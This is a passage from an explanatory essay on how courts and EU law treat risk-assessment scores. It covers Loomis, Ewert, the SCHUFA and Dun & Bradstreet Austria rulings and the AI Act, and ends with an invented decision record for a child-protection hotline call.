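- some studies have questioned whether it rates too many minority offenders as high-risk
- nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's own population
- its developers did not design it for sentencing.

All five are caveats in words, the format that lowered trust most in van der Bles and colleagues' experiments. A judge who reads them learns that the score may be wrong, but not by how much or in which direction. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that the warnings will make judges more sceptical, because judges cannot easily evaluate a tool and may anchor on a score once they have seen it. *Loomis* sets a stricter requirement for the judge's own reasons, which must explain what other factors independently support the sentence.

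The Supreme Court of Canada went further on accuracy in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, challenged five tools the prison service used to assess him, including the VRAG. He argued that nobody had shown they worked for Indigenous people. A statute required the service to take all reasonable steps to keep its information about prisoners "as accurate, up to date and complete as possible". The court held that the service had breached this duty, because it had known of the concern for years and kept using the tools without checking them. The court did not find that the tools were biased, and it rejected his constitutional claims. The ruling requires an agency to validate a tool for the people it uses the tool on, but offers little guidance on how staff should explain their own judgement.

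In the SCHUFA case (2023), a lender refused a loan after receiving a credit agency's score. The EU Court of Justice held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The General Data Protection Regulation allows such decisions only in limited circumstances and with safeguards, which include measures to reduce errors and the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. An agency whose staff almost never depart from a risk score might therefore struggle to argue that a person makes its decisions. A log of when staff override the score would be useful evidence for or against that argument.

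In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (2025), a mobile-phone company had refused a woman a contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had used her data to reach the result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, a regulator or court must weigh that claim against the person's rights. The court suggested that a company might explain how different data would have changed the result. The hotline could similarly tell the family that the risk would have been 17.5 per cent without the parent's jail term. That would help the family spot a wrong record, but would not show that the band rested on only a few past cases.

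The EU's AI Act is more specific about error. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to state in the instructions for use the system's tested accuracy, the known circumstances that could reduce it and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. The provider could comply without giving an error range for any individual score. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and override its output, but it does not require them to record why they overrode it. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, which may include the human's reasons.

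These duties do not all apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as some tools for policing and the courts, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which was due to apply from August 2026, but it covers only listed high-risk systems, so it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on it before the main duties begin. The list does not clearly include child-protection hotlines, so a European county could not assume that the Act covered its tool.

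### A one-page record for the hotline call

The law allows a county to design a better record than the minimum. In the invented record below, the supervisor has also phoned the clinic nurse, whose "no worry" has the likelihood ratio of 0.5 used earlier.

| Entry | Hotline call, completed on the day |
|---|---|
| Worker's opinion, 14:38, before the score | No immediate concern. Serious harm within a week: 1%. Placement within two years: 15%. |
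| Fact the tool lacks | Grandmother moved in last week and looks after the baby. Source: caller. Confirmed by telephone at 14:55. |
| Score, shown at 14:41 | 30 of 100 past families in this band had a child placed within two years. Range: 22 to 40%. |
| Known gaps in the score | Jail records from other counties not searched. Disagreement between models not measured. |
| Worker's record in this band | 40 earlier notes of "no immediate concern"; 6 children placed. The county closed many of these calls, so the true risk may have been higher. |
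| Further check, 15:05 | Clinic nurse saw the baby on Monday and has no worry. She had not spoken to the worker or the caller. |
| Action threshold | 20%, because the county counts a missed harm as four times as bad as a needless investigation. |
| Supervisor's estimate | About 10%, if the worker's note halves the odds. About 18% if the note is worthless. |
| Decision, 15:20 | Close the call. Offer a visit from a family-support worker this week. |
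| Reason for departing from the score | Lower estimate of this family's risk. No change to the threshold. |
| What would change the decision | A jail record in another county, the grandmother leaving, or new data putting the band's rate near 40%. |
| Outcomes to record | New reports, hospital visits and placements at 90 days and at two years. |

The supervisor's estimate depends on guesses, so the record also gives the less favourable figure. At a band rate of 40 per cent, the risk would be 25 per cent if the worker's note were worthless, and the supervisor should then investigate. An inquiry could disagree with her decision, but the record would show what she relied on and when she learned it.

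Completing the whole page for every call would take too much of the workers' time. The county could record the worker's opinion, the score and the outcome for every call, and require the rest of the page only for calls where the score and the worker's opinion point to different decisions and for a random sample of the others.
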